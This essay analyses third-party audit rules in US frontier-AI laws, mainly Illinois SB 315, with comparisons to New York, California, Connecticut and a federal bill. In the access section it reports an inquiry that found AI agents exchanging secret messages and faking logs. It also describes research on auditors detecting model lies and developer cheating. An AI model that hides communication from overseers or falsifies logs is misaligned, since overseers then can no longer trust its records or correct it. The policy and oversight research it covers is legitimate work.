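Published accounts of the audit requirements in New York's RAISE Act contradict one another. R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected to the "annual independent audits" in section 1421(4) of the bill. Crouse (2025), in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, reported that the bill the legislature had just passed required third-party audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, wrote that New York requires a single audit, when a developer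 first reaches a certain size.

Most of the confusion comes from the bill's successive versions. New York legislators reprint a bill under a new letter of the alphabet each time they amend it, and the coalition's letter was about an earlier print. The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment identifies the version passed in June 2025 as print B. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a summary of that print, lists a yearly review of the safety protocol among the developer's duties, but no audit. Legislators therefore very probably dropped the audit before the June vote, along with the bill's whistleblower rules, leaving no audit for Hochul's amendment to remove.

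New York's final law does not require audits either. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. The online essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer can meet this requirement with "cursory tick-box consultants" as well as with rigorous evaluators. Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the state senate, has since introduced a separate bill on third-party verification.

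| Bill | Audit duty at its strongest | Outcome | Stage of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yearly | Newsom vetoed the whole bill | After passage |
| California SB 53 | Yearly from 2030 | Legislators deleted it | Before final vote |
| New York RAISE Act | Yearly | Legislators deleted it | Very probably before final vote |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2027 | Enacted, starting in 2028 | Delayed before final vote |
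| Federal FRONTIER Act | Every six months | Not passed | None yet |

### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois act requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The enacted Illinois law limits the developer's choice of auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. No agency approves auditors in advance, so the developer decides whether a firm qualifies, and the attorney general would have to challenge a bad choice afterward.

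The auditor is entitled to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, take no notes, make no copies and keep what it learns confidential. The act does not specify who decides disputes over what is necessary. "Materials" plainly covers documents and test records, but an auditor who wanted to run the model might have to argue for access.

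The auditor then signs a report, which must state whether the developer "substantially complied". In it, the auditor describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and possible improvements, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The auditor also names the audit team, discloses conflicts of interest, and explains the methods and the kind of information reviewed.

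The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose a company's framework promises three safety tests before every release, and the company ran all three for eleven models but only two for the twelfth. An auditor could honestly report substantial compliance, and would mention the missing test only if they considered it material. Most auditors would surely mention a missing test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but they might disagree about a late test of its resistance to hacking.

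The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks, public reports on models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. An auditor doesn't have to look for unreported incidents but may still come across one, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

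Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

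Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, presumably through an investigation.

A developer that fails to get the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation, so the attorney general could use the auditor's findings to start a case, although a critical report is not a violation in itself. The act's main penalty section applies only to developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have allowed fines against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

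The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company that hires an auditor late in 2028 might not publish its first report until 2029.

### Why Illinois passed it

Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced a broader bill in February 2026, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which combined audits with child-protection plans for chatbots and rules written by the attorney general. She later used SB 315, an old placeholder bill, for a narrower text that kept the audits but gave the attorney general no general power to write rules. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), she filed this text on 11 May, the Senate passed an amended version 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May.

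Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the audit was contested in committee. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing that would prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". A week later, Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with changes requested or recommended by Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

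The table compares the first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (11 May 2026), with the final act. Legislators made all these changes before the final vote.

| Part of the audit scheme | 11 May draft | Final act | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | Later |
| What the auditor must list | Any noncompliance found | Material deviations, with reasons | Weaker |
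| What officials can read on request | The report, redacted only where federal law requires it | A copy with the company's redactions | Weaker |
| Limits on the auditor's work | None stated | The developer may require on-site review and ban notes and copies | Weaker |
| Who may audit | A third party that follows "best practices" | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer and no pay tied to the result | Stronger |
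| Registration and fees | None | Yearly registration, with developers paying the state's costs | Stronger |

Curran's complaint led to better rules on who can audit, while the companies gained an extra year and more control over what officials can see. It isn't clear from news reports who asked for which change, or whether Anthropic wanted the looser redaction rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI official Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators in April that matching state laws could "create a de facto national direction of travel", according to Dougherty. Anthropic official Cesar Fernandez said in a statement quoted by Governing that "enforceable accountability matters more and more" as models grow more powerful.

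The audit also required less of companies than its name suggests. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that it checks only whether a company follows its own framework, and that a company could do so fully and still release something risky. Developers that already publish frameworks had little reason to fear that test, especially with more than a year to prepare. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit first, so they can fix problems before anyone has to publish a report.

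Trade groups were less willing to accept audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but very few such startups reach the $500 million revenue threshold. Kudon also argued that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, which is a reason to revisit the threshold later but not to drop the audit. His better argument was that the audit broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework.

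The support of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the argument that California had to drop outside audits to win over the leading developers. But the two companies may have changed their views since the audits were dropped less than nine months earlier, or other groups may have been the main obstacle in California.

### Approved evaluators in California and Connecticut

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on standards for AI audits and assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the people who check AI systems, not the companies that build them.

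*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside bodies assess AI systems under California's SB 813. The state's Government Operations Agency can designate these bodies as "independent verification organizations" if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want the designation must get it by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

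California will therefore have approved evaluators that no developer has to use, while Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve auditors. A developer could hire one of California's approved evaluators for its Illinois audit, which would give it a good answer to anyone who questioned the auditor's competence.

Connecticut passed a pilot program in May 2026. Its Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five organizations to check AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily.

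### Whether a certificate should protect a company in court

Voluntary programs need to give companies a reason to join, and supporters of verification have often proposed legal protection. An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies with certified AI systems a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters argued that companies would accept serious scrutiny in exchange for more predictable legal risk, and that expert evaluators could judge safety better than juries.

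The main objection is that an injured person could lose a case because of a certificate from an organization that the company chose and paid. Organizations competing for clients would also have a reason to make certification easy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator tested. Developers update chatbots often, so a certificate from March may be poor evidence about the product that hurt somebody in November.

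The defense does not appear to have survived in California. In comparing the enacted laws, Kalkar and colleagues mention a benefit in court only for Connecticut, where a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That sounds much weaker than a defense, since a judge or jury could presumably weigh the verification against other evidence.

The Illinois act gives companies no legal protection for passing an audit. It leaves rights and remedies under other laws untouched, so a company with a clean audit can still lose a lawsuit. The company could show the clean report to a jury, but a plaintiff could also use a report that lists deviations. That may make the reports more useful to the public, but it also gives a developer a strong reason to argue with its auditor about what counts as "material".

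The federal draft of June 2026 would have allowed lawsuits against evaluators only for willful misconduct. That would have reassured firms entering a new and risky business but also weakened one of the few penalties for careless work.

### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to significantly limit the pool of auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, disagreed, telling Capitol News Illinois that a "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms already existed and that large accounting firms could also do the work.

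Didech is probably right that enough audit firms exist, since only a few developers need an audit each year. But a small market makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. If an auditor has three possible clients, losing one could cost it a third of its income.

Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. An auditor with no financial interest in a developer might still find its choices natural because a former colleague made them. Their paper may also be biased, because they work in the evaluation business and would benefit from more demand for it. Their concern is still reasonable, and they apply it to their own field.

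The Illinois act's ban on financial interests may soon matter. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, and Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business. If Anthropic held a stake in that business, the act would bar the business from auditing Anthropic. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the two companies only have a contract, because the act doesn't define "financial interest".

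Companies in other industries also pay their own auditors. But in the United States, a federal board inspects the firms that audit public companies' finances, and investors can sue over a bad audit. Illinois has neither safeguard for AI audits, which supports Bullock's prediction that auditors will compete to cause the least trouble.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluations through a fund run by an administrator, instead of paying their evaluators directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the state's costs under the act. Legislators could collect audit fees the same way and let the state assign the auditors, which would make audit firms less afraid of losing a client.

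Illinois avoided one problem with New York City's audits of hiring software, which was that employers could commission a bias audit and keep it private. An Illinois developer can be fined for not publishing its report.

### No agreed standard

According to SCETV's *Illinois lawmakers pass legislation on AI regulation, insurance rates*, the American Innovators Network complained that the audits would rely on "auditing standards that do not yet exist". Ninia Linero of TechNet said that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

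Both objections would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe. Comparing a company's conduct with its written framework is a more familiar job. If a framework requires two executives to approve each release, an auditor can look for both signatures. Existing auditing standards explain how to sample records and document the evidence.

An auditor can't find a deviation from a vague promise to "take appropriate steps", so the companies with the weakest frameworks may get the cleanest reports. The attorney general's rules in Edly-Allen's February bill might have fixed that.

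### Access and security

An outsider with access to a developer's systems could leak trade secrets or give hackers another way in. The Illinois restrictions on copying and note-taking address much of this concern, though they make the auditor's work somewhat harder. Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar protections, including secure rooms for sensitive material. They also want a neutral authority to settle disputes over access, which Illinois lacks. They say an auditor should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information.

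The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, by METR and Redwood Research, illustrates what can happen when a company can limit access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from their report.

The investigators still found the agents' secret messages and faked logs, so a limited inquiry can be valuable. But without access to the main model, they could not rerun it to see whether it would do the same thing again.

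An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the materials needed for the audit, without first having to agree on a list of questions. The company could still redact the published report and require the auditor to work on its premises, and it might refuse to let the auditor run the model. The yearly audit covers compliance with the framework and related duties, so it would not replace an investigation after an accident.

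Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity each one could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. In one task, the auditors had to catch a developer that cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to internal activity was decisive.

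Another task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. The first level of internal access was crucial, and further access added much less. On kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

The cheating test used small classifiers, so its exact results may not apply to frontier models. But it supports the idea that an auditor who sees only what a company provides will struggle to notice when the company provides the wrong thing. This matters more for testing a model than for checking whether executives signed a form, but some framework promises are about how a model behaves.

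### What California lost

The audits dropped from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so removing them could not have affected anything that happened in 2026. After 2030, they could have addressed disputes like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to examine the company's records and take a position on whether it had complied. Without an auditor, outsiders can only compare OpenAI's public documents.

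California may get much of that benefit from Illinois, and sooner. The same companies will publish the Illinois reports, and most will probably use one framework for all three states. If a report lists a material deviation, California's attorney general can consider suing under SB 53.

Relying on Illinois is risky because its legislature or Congress could end the audits without California's consent. The FRONTIER Act would displace the Illinois audit requirement, though it would require evaluations twice a year. The Illinois act has some protection against weaker federal rules that don't displace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer can follow a federal system instead only if that system also requires independent audits, a condition missing from the California and New York laws.

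### The first Illinois reports

The first reports will show whether auditors are willing to name material deviations by the clients who pay them, how much companies redact, and whether auditors describe records they requested but did not get. Short, heavily redacted reports that all find substantial compliance would support the view that California gave up little, especially if outsiders had already documented a violation that the auditor missed.

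The attorney general's response matters as much. If a report lists a serious deviation, he could demand the unredacted copy, sue, or ask the company to fix the problem and say publicly that it had. Any of these would show that audits can lead to enforcement. If he did nothing, he could not claim that he was unaware of the problem, and developers would learn that a bad report has few consequences.

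Legislators won't automatically get a summary of the results, because the act does not require the emergency management agency's annual report to cover the audits. The first report is due by 1 January 2029 and must include figures on incidents and any recommended changes to the act. Someone will have to compare the companies' reports, which a journalist or legislative aide could do in a week because there are only a few large developers.
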